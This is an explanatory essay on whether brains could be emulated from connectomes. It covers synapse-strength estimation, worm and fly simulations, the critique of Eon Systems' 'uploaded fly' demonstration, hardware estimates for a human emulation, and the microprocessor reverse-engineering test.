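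To find out which errors do the most damage, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, made 100 versions of a similar circuit, all with a normal rhythm, and randomly altered their conductances by up to 100 per cent. In every version, changing the neurons' own ion channels disrupted the rhythm more than changing the synapses did. An ordinary connectome doesn't record those channels. The result may not apply to circuits that store memories, where synapse strengths probably matter more than in a circuit that repeats one rhythm.

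Disturbing a circuit can narrow the possibilities. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons, where the resulting shifts in timing can reveal connection strengths. Prinz and colleagues likewise expected that fewer of their circuits would remain if each also had to work under a range of neuromodulators.

The same approach can identify models that reproduce brain activity without capturing the mechanism behind it. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* fitted artificial networks to recordings from mice, then tested how well they predicted the effects of switching particular types of cell on or off with light. Standard networks did badly, even those that best fit the undisturbed activity. Networks that included the connections between cell types did better. In Sandberg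 and Bostrom's terms, the standard networks simulated the recorded activity but did not emulate the circuit.

### How many neurons researchers would have to record

If the wiring is known but the neurons' own properties aren't, recordings from some of the neurons may be enough to predict the activity of the rest. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out how many neurons must be recorded. They used an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a brain. A "student" network had the same connections but not the same settings for individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They adjusted those settings until the student matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the others.

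Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the method on several artificial networks, two of which used real wiring from flies. Using the connectome and recordings from some of the neurons, the model predicted the activity of the others well above chance, even when only a small number were recorded. Without the connectome, the method failed. The number of neurons they had to record depended not on the size of the network but on the dimensionality of its activity, meaning the number of independent patterns needed to describe what the whole network is doing. For example, if a thousand neurons all follow one shared rhythm, recording a few may be enough to tune the model for all of them, but it takes many more if the neurons follow hundreds of independent patterns.

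The finding makes the copying route look more feasible, because nobody will be able to record 86 billion neurons in a living person. But the student had advantages that a model built from a brain scan wouldn't. It was given the connections of the whole network, and the teacher was another artificial network rather than living tissue with peptides and unknown ion channels. Nobody knows the dimensionality of a human brain's activity over a lifetime of doing different things, and a recording made while someone lies in a laboratory would probably miss many of those dimensions.

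In animals, wiring data can also be combined with experiments. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes stimulating a fly's neurons at random and using the connectome as a starting assumption about which ones can affect which others. Knowing the wiring makes the experiment much more efficient, but the experiment is still necessary.

### Synapse size as a guide to strength

The best evidence that anatomy can provide some of the numbers missing from a wiring diagram, such as the strength of each connection, comes from single synapses. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler and colleagues kept slices of mouse cortex alive and recorded from pairs of connected neurons to measure how strongly one drove the other. They then used an electron microscope to find the synapses between the same two cells. Synapse strength increased linearly with size.

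A connectome made with an electron microscope already shows the size of each synapse, so this could add approximate strengths to the map of connections. That would remove one of the largest unknowns in the table above, although C's threshold would still be missing.

Synapse size probably doesn't predict strength precisely enough to read off the strength of every connection. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity*, a theoretical study of how to recover memories from a wiring map, models the link between size and strength as strong but imperfect by adding random noise. Counting synapses is a poorer guide to strength than measuring their size. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* cites recordings from pairs of rat neurons whose connections varied 20-fold in strength, which was only weakly related to the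 number of synapses. The scientists who made those recordings concluded that the variation came mainly from differences in how likely each synapse was to release its neurotransmitter. In flies, too, two connections with the same number of synapses can differ in strength, according to *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila*.

### Wiring and activity from the same mouse

The MICrONS project provides the largest test in a mammal of whether wiring predicts activity. Its researchers showed natural videos to a mouse while recording more than 70,000 excitatory neurons over 14 sessions. Then they killed the mouse and mapped the wiring of the same cubic millimetre of visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges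 the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, researchers have matched nearly 12,000 of the recorded neurons to their counterparts on the map.

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) found that neurons that respond to similar features of a scene are more likely to be connected, both within an area of the cortex and between areas. So a neuron's connections carry information about what it responds to. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) found that the connections also reflect a hierarchy in how much an image can change before a neuron stops responding.

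These are tendencies across thousands of neurons, and they can't be used to work out from the map exactly what a given neuron will do. The project's most accurate predictions of activity come from a model that learned from the recordings rather than from the wiring. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* uses this model to predict the anatomy of neurons from their activity, but someone copying a dead brain has to predict activity from anatomy.

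Results for the fly's visual system are similarly mixed. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model that combined the real wiring with random values for everything else. The model correctly predicted which cells prefer light and which prefer dark, but not which direction of motion they detect.

### How complicated one neuron is

Real neurons do more than add up their inputs, as the neurons in the example with A, B and C do, because their branches can amplify some combinations of signals before these reach the cell body. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed networks five to eight layers deep to predict the model's spikes to the millisecond. When they removed NMDA receptors from the model, a network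 with a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors let through more current when the membrane around them is already active.

The depth of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends partly on the kind of network used, so this result doesn't mean that every neuron contains the equivalent of a deep network. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same data with fewer than 10,000 adjustable values, using a model neuron with several internal memories that fade at different speeds. Both groups were imitating another model, not a living cell, but their results suggest that a synapse's position on the branches can matter as well as its strength. A scan records these positions and the shapes of the branches, but a model built from point neurons, which would meet the standard for a minimal brain emulation, discards them.

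Modelling each neuron's branches adds more unknown values. *Jaxley* (2025) trained a network with 64 anatomically detailed neurons in its middle layer to recognise handwritten digits, which required setting 55,000 values for ion channels and 51,000 for synapses. The software found values that worked, but many other sets might work equally well, and copying a particular person's brain requires the values in that brain.

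### Neuromodulators and glia

Even a perfect set of values would be right for only one state of the brain. The lobster's pyloric circuit, with its wiring unchanged, produces many different rhythms when experimenters apply different neuromodulators. Randi and colleagues describe the connectome as containing a set of possible circuits, from which neuromodulation and learning select. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons in worms whose relation to behaviour changes with the animal's state.

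A scan might record which receptors each neuron has, and so which modulators can affect it, but working out how strongly and for how long would be much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that measurements of neuromodulators and neuropeptides in living brains are still sparse, and that most models leave neuromodulation out.

Glia can change behaviour too. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues placed zebrafish larvae in a virtual environment where swimming no longer moved them forward. The fish tried harder for a while and then gave up. Each failed attempt activated neurons that release noradrenaline, which raised the activity of glial cells until they helped to stop the swimming. When the researchers disabled the glia, the fish kept trying. A copy of only the fish's neurons might therefore fail to give up when swimming doesn't work.

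The fish experiment shows only that at least one behaviour depends on glia. A human brain may depend on them in similar ways, but nobody knows how many of their effects a model would have to include. Some could be as simple as a counter that adds up failures and resets.

### Update rules and why a scan can't show them

A person's brain keeps changing after a scan. A copy needs update rules, which describe how synapses and neurons change with experience. Without them, it couldn't form new memories, break a habit or get over a fright.

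The methods that can image every synapse destroy the tissue, so they show each synapse at only one moment. Experimenters get around this by comparing different animals. *Fear Learning Increases the Number of Polyribosomes Associated with Excitatory and Inhibitory Synapses in the Barrel Cortex* (2013), for example, compared trained animals with untrained ones and found larger synapses in the trained group, at least where the synapses had protein-making machinery nearby. This comparison shows what training does on average, but not how big any particular synapse was beforehand or which events made it grow.

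Some rules work against change. *Prolonged Activity Deprivation Causes Pre- and Postsynaptic Compensatory Plasticity at Neocortical Excitatory Synapses* (2024) describes slices of cortex that researchers kept silent with a nerve toxin. These slices had fewer excitatory synapses than untreated ones, but the synapses were larger, which may have compensated for the missing activity. Neuroscientists call such adjustments homeostatic plasticity. They help keep a brain's activity within a workable range while learning alters it.

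A single scan can still give clues about how learning changes synapses. If two neurons share two synapses, both synapses have experienced much the same activity, so a learning rule based on that activity should have changed them in the same way. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) applies this idea to a map of mouse cortex. Its statistical model treats each synapse's size as the sum of a part with only two possible values and a part that varies smoothly. The two-valued parts of paired synapses usually agreed, but the smooth parts didn't. Learning may therefore switch these synapses between a small and a large state, while the smooth variation may come mostly from random fluctuation.

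That would help someone copying a brain, because a scanner would only have to tell small from large for these synapses. But we would still know little about how many experiences it takes to switch a synapse from one size to the other. Suppose two synapses both have a strength of 1 today, so a scan shows no difference between them, but each learning event strengthens one by 1 per cent and the other by 2 per cent. After 100 events their strengths would be about 2.7 and 7.2, although real synapses would stop growing well before that.

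Light microscopes can follow some labelled synapses near the surface of a living mouse's brain for days or weeks, but they don't show the full wiring around each one. The more practical approach is to measure the rules for how synapses change in each type of neuron, using animals and living human tissue removed during surgery, then apply those rules to the scanned brain. This could work if people share the rules and differ mainly in what they have learned. If they also differ in how readily their synapses change, the copy would need that person's rates, either from molecules that a scan can detect or from tests before death.

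Errors here would be easy to miss at first, because a copy could wake with the right memories and answer every question as the original would. But if its synapses strengthened too readily after a bad experience, it might become fearful after something that wouldn't have bothered the original. If they changed too slowly, it might remember its childhood perfectly but struggle to learn a new colleague's name. Errors in the homeostatic rules could shift its usual level of activity away from the original's, and perhaps make it calmer or more restless. Friends couldn't detect these errors by talking to the copy on its first day, and when they later noticed a change, they couldn't be sure that the original wouldn't have changed too.

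## Computer models built from real wiring

Researchers have built and run computer models from the wiring maps of worms and flies. They have also run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but the wiring in those was invented. The worm and fly models are therefore the best evidence of how much behaviour a copied connectome can produce.

### One model neuron, step by step

Most of the fly models use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. These add up their inputs, gradually lose what they have collected, and fire when the total reaches a threshold. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, give the equations and values from a model of the whole fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024:

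τ_m dv/dt = −v + g, τ_g dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, and g is the input still acting on it. The time constants τ_m (20 milliseconds) and τ_g (5 milliseconds) set how quickly v and g fade. When another neuron fires, each of its synapses onto this neuron adds 0.275 millivolts to g after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, or subtracts the same amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. If v passes 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, v and g return to zero, and the neuron does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

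In each one-millisecond step, v changes by (g − v)/20 and g loses a fifth of its value. Suppose two neurons each have 100 excitatory synapses onto a third, and their spikes arrive three milliseconds apart.

| Time (ms) | What happens | g (mV) | v (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First spike arrives | 27.5 | 0 |
| 1 | | 22.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | | 17.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Second spike arrives | 41.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | | 33.3 | 5.1 |
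| 5 | | 26.6 | 6.5 |
| 6 | v reaches 7.5, so the neuron fires | 0 | 0 |

Without the second spike, v would have peaked at about 4.5 millivolts and then decayed. A neuron acting alone needs roughly 160 synapses onto another neuron to make it fire, and most connections in the fly's brain have fewer than 100, so neurons usually have to act together.

In this model, neurons differ only in their connections. They all have the same threshold and time constants, none has branches, and their synapses never change.

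### The worm

The worm's nervous system is small but awkward to model. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, so integrate-and-fire models represent them poorly. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, offers several kinds of model neuron, including detailed ones that simulate ion channels, and connects them to a simulated body that can crawl.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two large gaps in OpenWorm. Signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the model can't react to what the body touches or smells. And biologists have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels electrically, so the modellers have to borrow values from other species. OpenWorm doesn't yet reproduce the worm's learning or its ability to find its way by smell and temperature.

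BAAIWorm, published in 2024, reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes and body and adds the missing feedback. It has 136 neurons, a little under half of the worm's total, divided into very short compartments with 14 kinds of ion channel. The simulated worm has 96 muscles and zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. It moves forward less well if the modellers remove the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons.

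Much of this realism comes from fitting. The BAAIWorm team checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. A computer then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those in recordings from real worms. The adjustments didn't have to match what is known about each neuron's transmitter, so a synapse that excites its target in the model might inhibit it in the animal. The model also leaves out neuropeptides.

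Another group, led by Quilee Simeon, ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated, from how quickly the networks improved with more data, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

Computing power does not hold worm models back. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) ran a 302-neuron model derived from OpenWorm on a single neuromorphic chip, at least 500 times faster than with the usual software.

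### The fly brain with one fitted number

Shiu and colleagues fitted almost none of their model's parameters. They gave all of the roughly 140,000 neurons the same properties. To set the strength of each connection, they counted its synapses, made the count positive or negative according to the predicted transmitter, and multiplied it by one constant for the whole brain. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they found this constant, the 0.275 millivolts in the example above, by trial and error.

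They chose the constant so that activating sugar-sensing neurons would fire MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, so the link from sugar to MN9 is partly built in. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) report in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that changing the constant by 30 per cent made little difference. But the model also predicted which other neurons drive feeding and which drive grooming, and experiments confirmed most of these predictions. Activity in the model also stays contained. When Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 sugar neurons, only a few hundred others fired.

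Modeling the fly's visual system required more than one constant, because a network with the real wiring but random values for everything else had failed to predict which direction of motion each cell prefers. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring, which covers 64 types of cell, and trained the remaining values until the network could detect motion. The trained network's activity matched recordings from dozens of experiments on real flies.

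This training uses knowledge of what a circuit does to fill in missing measurements. It worked because biologists already knew these cells detect motion, but nobody could write a training task for circuits that hold one person's memories of school.

### Eon Systems and the "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video showing a flickering image of a brain beside a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, published on 8 March, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said it had "91% behavior accuracy". Millions of people saw the claim.

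Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the demonstration worked. It joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built, in a loop with four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
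2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands.
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

The team picked the output neurons by hand, based on earlier research. DNa01 and DNa02 controlled steering, oDN1 controlled forward speed, aDN1 started grooming, and MN9 started feeding. Real flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body.

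The brain model sent its commands to controllers that their designers had already trained to move the body by imitating real flies. The model could set a speed or a direction but didn't coordinate the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that, and the demonstration included none of them.

The image of the brain was also misleading. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, points out that the lit-up activity came from Lappalainen's visual model, which is separate from Shiu's. Eon fed the visual activity into the brain model but described this input as somewhat "decorative", since it had little influence on what the fly did.

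Eon disclosed most of the limitations itself. Andregg wrote that nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the virtual fly couldn't form long-term memories because its synapses never changed. Eon added in its technical post that the team chose the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily, that the model has no hunger, hormones or arousal, and that nobody should treat the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's whole range of behaviour. Andregg didn't explain how the 91 per cent was measured. Shiu's group had reported a similar success rate for the predictions of the brain model without a body.

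The best-known critique, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, argues that the connectome may have contributed very little to what viewers saw. A short script could replace it by telling the body to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same, because the realistic movement comes from the body's controllers. The Carboncopies Foundation similarly argues that the controllers could turn random signals into steps. It adds that the virtual world was so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at any moment.

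Andregg replied in The Verge that there are levels of uploading. The critics answered that by this definition, any model that uses real wiring is a partial upload, including Shiu's model before Eon gave it a body.

The critics are right about the video. Shiu's earlier predictions about feeding and grooming are still good evidence that the wiring matters, but they don't depend on the demonstration. To show that the connectome was controlling the virtual fly, Eon would have had to replace the connectome with scrambled wiring or a script and show that the behaviour got worse. Its post describes no such comparison. The Carboncopies Foundation would also require the model's neurons to fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. One existing test of this kind measures how well models of zebrafish larvae predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons from the previous 10 seconds.

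It is also unclear whether Eon uploaded a particular fly, which matters for the copying route. The wiring came from one real female, but the model gives all its neurons the same properties. Nobody knows what she had learned, and nobody has checked whether the model behaves more like her than like another fly.

Shiu also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* survey with four other people. He worked on Eon's virtual fly and owns shares in the company. The survey discloses his shares and lists Andregg among the experts who helped. It appeared before the demonstration, but its favourable account of fly models covers Shiu's own work.

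### Flies that play video games

Eon's map had no nerve cord, so the team had to guess how the brain's commands reach the legs. The male fly's map includes one, and its release in 2026 led to many demonstrations on social media. People connected the fly's wiring to a robot, Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music.

Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most didn't use the connectome for the whole path from sensation to movement. The person who made the Beat Saber fly said it had overtrained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, people had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or trained the connections themselves. Such a program can learn the task regardless of the wiring beneath it. Minnick and colleagues cite a case in which researchers connected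 a worm's wiring to a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly.

### A fly with no trained connections

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues reported a model with no trained parts between the network and the body. They built it from a map of one adult female's brain and nerve cord. It has 172,433 neurons and 11.75 million connections, and every neuron has the values from Shiu's model. They compared it with a rewired version in which each neuron keeps its number of connections and their signs but has random partners. Eon's demonstration lacked this kind of control.

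They first tested the network without a body, on 15 pathways whose roles in real flies were already known. They wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven pathways passed, and all seven depended on the real wiring. For example, sugar neurons made MN9 fire, and bitter neurons suppressed that response. Neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, which triggers the fly's escape jump. Four pathways worked only in part or under special conditions, and four failed.

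One of the partial failures came from a known gap in the map. In real flies, electrical synapses help carry the jump signal from the giant fibre to a motor neuron. The map records only chemical synapses, and those from the giant fibre make up just 0.5 per cent of the motor neuron's input. The signal didn't get through in the model until the researchers added a connection by hand. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's input, although this cutoff depends on the strength and threshold that Shiu's group chose.

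Two of the seven successes are weaker than they look. Both involve neurons that steer the fly, and each neuron passed if it increased the drive to the legs on its own side. In the simulated body, that turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The steering neuron DNa02 normally works by reducing activity in the legs, but the simulated network was silent, so there was no activity to reduce. When the researchers gave every neuron a little random input, DNa02 had the right effect, but slightly too weakly to pass. The same input also weakened the response to sugar so much that it no longer passed.

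The model was worst at smell. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, neurons in a learning centre called the mushroom body, respond to any one odour. In the model, about 68 per cent responded whatever the odour, and they kept firing after the input stopped. Part of the error came from software that had labelled two large inhibitory neurons as excitatory. Correcting the labels lowered the figure to 42 per cent. Reducing one class of excitatory synapse to 15 per cent of its strength lowered it to about 6 per cent. The map is also incomplete, with about a fifth as many output synapses per Kenyon cell as an earlier map.

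The researchers then put the uncorrected network into the NeuroMechFly body and tested it in nine arenas with walls and 32 sources of odour. They ran 20 trials in each arena, each with different random inputs.

| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired network | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

They also recorded the leg commands from the runs with real wiring and replayed them to a body that started 30 degrees off course. With the network unable to respond to its senses, the fly reached only 2 per cent of the sources. It reached 94 per cent when the network stayed in control from the same starting position, so the successful flies weren't following a fixed route.

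A rule written by the researchers, rather than the connectome, did most of the steering towards the food. The rule compared the strength of the odour on the fly's left and right and turned the fly accordingly. The network's main contribution was a single number, the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. It was about 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the rewired network, where the mushroom body was almost silent.

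In a separate arena with three sources, the researchers set the number to 1.44 by hand. The fly without a mushroom body then reached every source, and the rewired fly reached 85 per cent of them. A constant could replace most of what the connectome contributes to this task, as a script might have done in Eon's video. The experiment does show that the real wiring produces a strong signal to approach and that the same neurons with random partners don't. But Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

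They also let the fly learn, which it couldn't do in Shiu's model or Eon's. They added a rule that weakened certain synapses from the Kenyon cells whenever a reinforcement signal was on. Before training, all 20 flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did. But the uncorrected network learned to avoid the odour even when the reinforcement came without it, because its Kenyon cells fired all the time. In the version with the reduced synapses, flies avoided the odour only if it had accompanied the reinforcement. The researchers supplied both the learning rule and the reinforcement, so this doesn't show that a scan could reveal either.

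Another of their experiments bears on how complete a scan must be. When they disabled a random 20 per cent of the eligible neurons, the fly still reached an average of 2.5 of the three sources. When they disabled only the 1 per cent with the most synapses, it reached none and could barely drive its legs. A model could therefore meet a standard of including 95 per cent of neurons and still lack the most important ones.

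### Mouse cortex, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Researchers modelling mammal brains have to generate most of the wiring from statistics. In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions ran a model of the entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The cells were detailed, but software generated the connections between them using data from many animals.

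The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded in Lausanne in 2005, pioneered this approach. Rosen and colleagues cite it as a prominent example of using supercomputers to build detailed models of the cortex. In 2015 the project published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons. Its software calculated likely connections from the shapes and positions of the cells.

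In 2009 Markram predicted that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 he helped to start the European Union's Human Brain Project, which had a budget of about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists protested about its narrow aims and its management. New leaders then moved it towards shared data and computing tools for brain research. The project ended in September 2023 without a working model of a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models and software.

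These projects had powerful computers but no wiring map of a mammal's brain to run on them. The copying route would start from a scan, so their failure to produce a human brain is weak evidence against it. Their failure is still a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when a machine will reproduce a human brain.

### Models with as many neurons as a human brain

Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues modelled a human-sized cerebellum on Japan's K computer, with 68 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. They took cell densities from anatomical studies and connected the cells at random, with a probability that depended on the distance between them. The model reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and its main output cells fired at rates within the range seen in animals. It used nearly 83,000 processors and ran 578 times slower than a real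 cerebellum.

Wenlian Lu and colleagues went further with a model of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,000 graphics processing units (GPUs). It ran roughly 120 times slower than real time and had fewer than half as many synapses as the lowest common estimate for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such runs as feasibility studies. The runs show that a computer can handle a network of this size, but neither model contains the wiring of a real person's brain.

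### Computing power and memory for a human emulation

To estimate what an emulation would need, Zanichelli and colleagues consider a moderately detailed model. Each neuron has five compartments with ion channels, and each synapse becomes temporarily stronger or weaker with use. By their published figures, updating everything 10,000 times a second takes about 3.45 million operations a second for each neuron and 80,000 for each synapse. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, that makes:

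- neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second
- synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19, and synapses account for 98 per cent of it. This total is between the 2008 roadmap's figures for a spiking network and for a model with ion channels.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so the model would need about 209,000 of them to run in real time. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which then had 100,000 H100s, could do this. But the speed they quote for Colossus applies to multiplying large tables of numbers, which is what AI systems mostly do. The scattered connections of a brain don't fit that pattern, and at the H100's speed for ordinary operations, Colossus would have had about half the computing power needed.

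Running the model this way would take more than 209,000 chips, because every update also has to fetch each synapse's data from memory. At 16 bytes per synapse, that comes to about 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so millions of chips would be needed unless the program could reuse most of the data.

Most of that work is unnecessary. If neurons fire about once a second on average, a synapse receives no spike in nearly all of the 10,000 steps. A program can wait until a spike arrives and then calculate how the synapse has changed since the previous spike, which takes about 100 operations. The synapses then need only about 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second in total. The neurons still need 3 × 10^17, so the whole model would need fewer than 5,000 H100s for its arithmetic.

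Memory then becomes the limit, since the computer has to store every synapse whether or not it is active. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes.

| What the computer stores | Memory (petabytes) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes per synapse, no lasting changes | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| 32 bytes per synapse, so that synapses can learn | 5.4 | 68,000 |
| The same with less precise numbers | 3.5 | 44,000 |
| The same after discarding more than half of the synapses | 1.6 | 20,000 |

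So 20,000 chips would be enough only if the builders discarded most of the connections, presumably starting with the weakest. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work after that, and in a copy of a person some of the weak connections might hold memories. Keeping every connection would take an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 chips. If a human brain has 10^15 synapses, as Wang and colleagues assume, each of these figures would be about six times larger.

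El Capitan, an American supercomputer, already has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, which is in principle just enough to hold a version that learns. Sending spikes between thousands of chips would slow the simulation down, and connections between chips have improved much more slowly than the chips themselves.

These figures depend on five compartments per neuron being enough. The simulation has to update the neurons at every step, even when it doesn't update the synapses, so the computation they need grows with the number of compartments. With 100 compartments each, the neurons would need about 6 × 10^18 operations a second, or some 90,000 H100s, and arithmetic would again be the limit. The estimate also leaves out glia and neuromodulators.

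## Tests of reverse-engineering on systems whose design is known

Researchers can run a model of a fly brain's wiring without understanding the brain, but the algorithmic route requires them to work out what procedure a brain follows and write it down. This route assumes that the methods of neuroscience, given enough data, can recover an algorithm from a working system. A computer chip is a better test of that assumption than a brain, because engineers know how the chip works, while nobody knows what algorithm a brain follows.

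### A microprocessor running Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the microprocessor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 switching transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record the state of every transistor at every moment. They ran the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, without a player because the simulation was too slow, and treated each game as a behaviour.

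The researchers knew that a good answer would describe how the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. It would also explain that the adding circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

To analyse the wiring, they used an algorithm designed to find cell types in connectomes. It sorted the transistors in one region into groups, such as those that hold a stored value and those that mostly reverse a signal. The patterns were real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups fell far short of explaining how it computes.

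For the lesion study, they disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" position, then checked whether each of the three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three. Another 200 were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Disabling any of the rest had no effect on whether the games drew their first frame.

Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as addition, so removing it stops any game that needs that operation to start up. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist with these results might conclude that some are. A different set of games would probably have made different transistors look specialised. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, but it is very hard to find a behaviour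 that uses only one function of a brain.

The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains.

| Method | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves, which compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly preferred certain brightnesses | The five examples they displayed have no direct role in setting brightness |
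| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs were nearly independent, but the group as a whole was not | Very simple interactions can produce this pattern, which also occurs in brains |
| Average activity in each region | Different regions had different rhythms, much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | The registers affected the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator did not affect the registers | The influence runs in both directions |
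| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock or its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The wiring diagram did not explain how the chip worked, but it made a working simulation possible. The copying route therefore succeeded on this chip, while the standard methods for finding an algorithm failed. This comparison makes copying look easier than it would be for a brain, because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs and nobody knows this for most neurons.

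### Defences of the methods

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on a brain than on the chip. They agree that the differences between the two are a reason for caution, since brains are noisy, work on many things in parallel and can often compensate for damage. But they point out that the chip should have been easier to understand in other ways, because it has one type of component, behaves identically on every run and allows any experiment.

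Another defence is that brain areas specialise more than parts of a chip do, so tuning curves and lesions should reveal more. Jonas and Kording accept that this may be true, but note that careful studies have found that neurons within a single area respond in very varied ways. They also accept that disabling something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might show roughly where a function is, but they don't count that as understanding how the function works.

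Defenders of these methods could add that the test was unfair in one respect. The three games differ only in their programs, which a cartridge supplies to the processor, so studying the transistors alone could not have revealed the rules of Donkey Kong. If brains have no separate software, as McLean argues, damaging brain tissue may be more informative than damaging a general-purpose chip.

The experiment is strong evidence against expecting standard analysis to extract an algorithm from a huge dataset, but weaker evidence against research guided by a good theory. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them. They also expect progress from methods that search for hierarchies or compare several processors. The algorithmic route therefore needs good guesses about what to look for, as well as better recordings.

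### What makes a problem intractable

Better methods might not be enough if the search is too hard. Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case in at most about n^c steps, where c is a fixed number, and intractable if no such algorithm exists.

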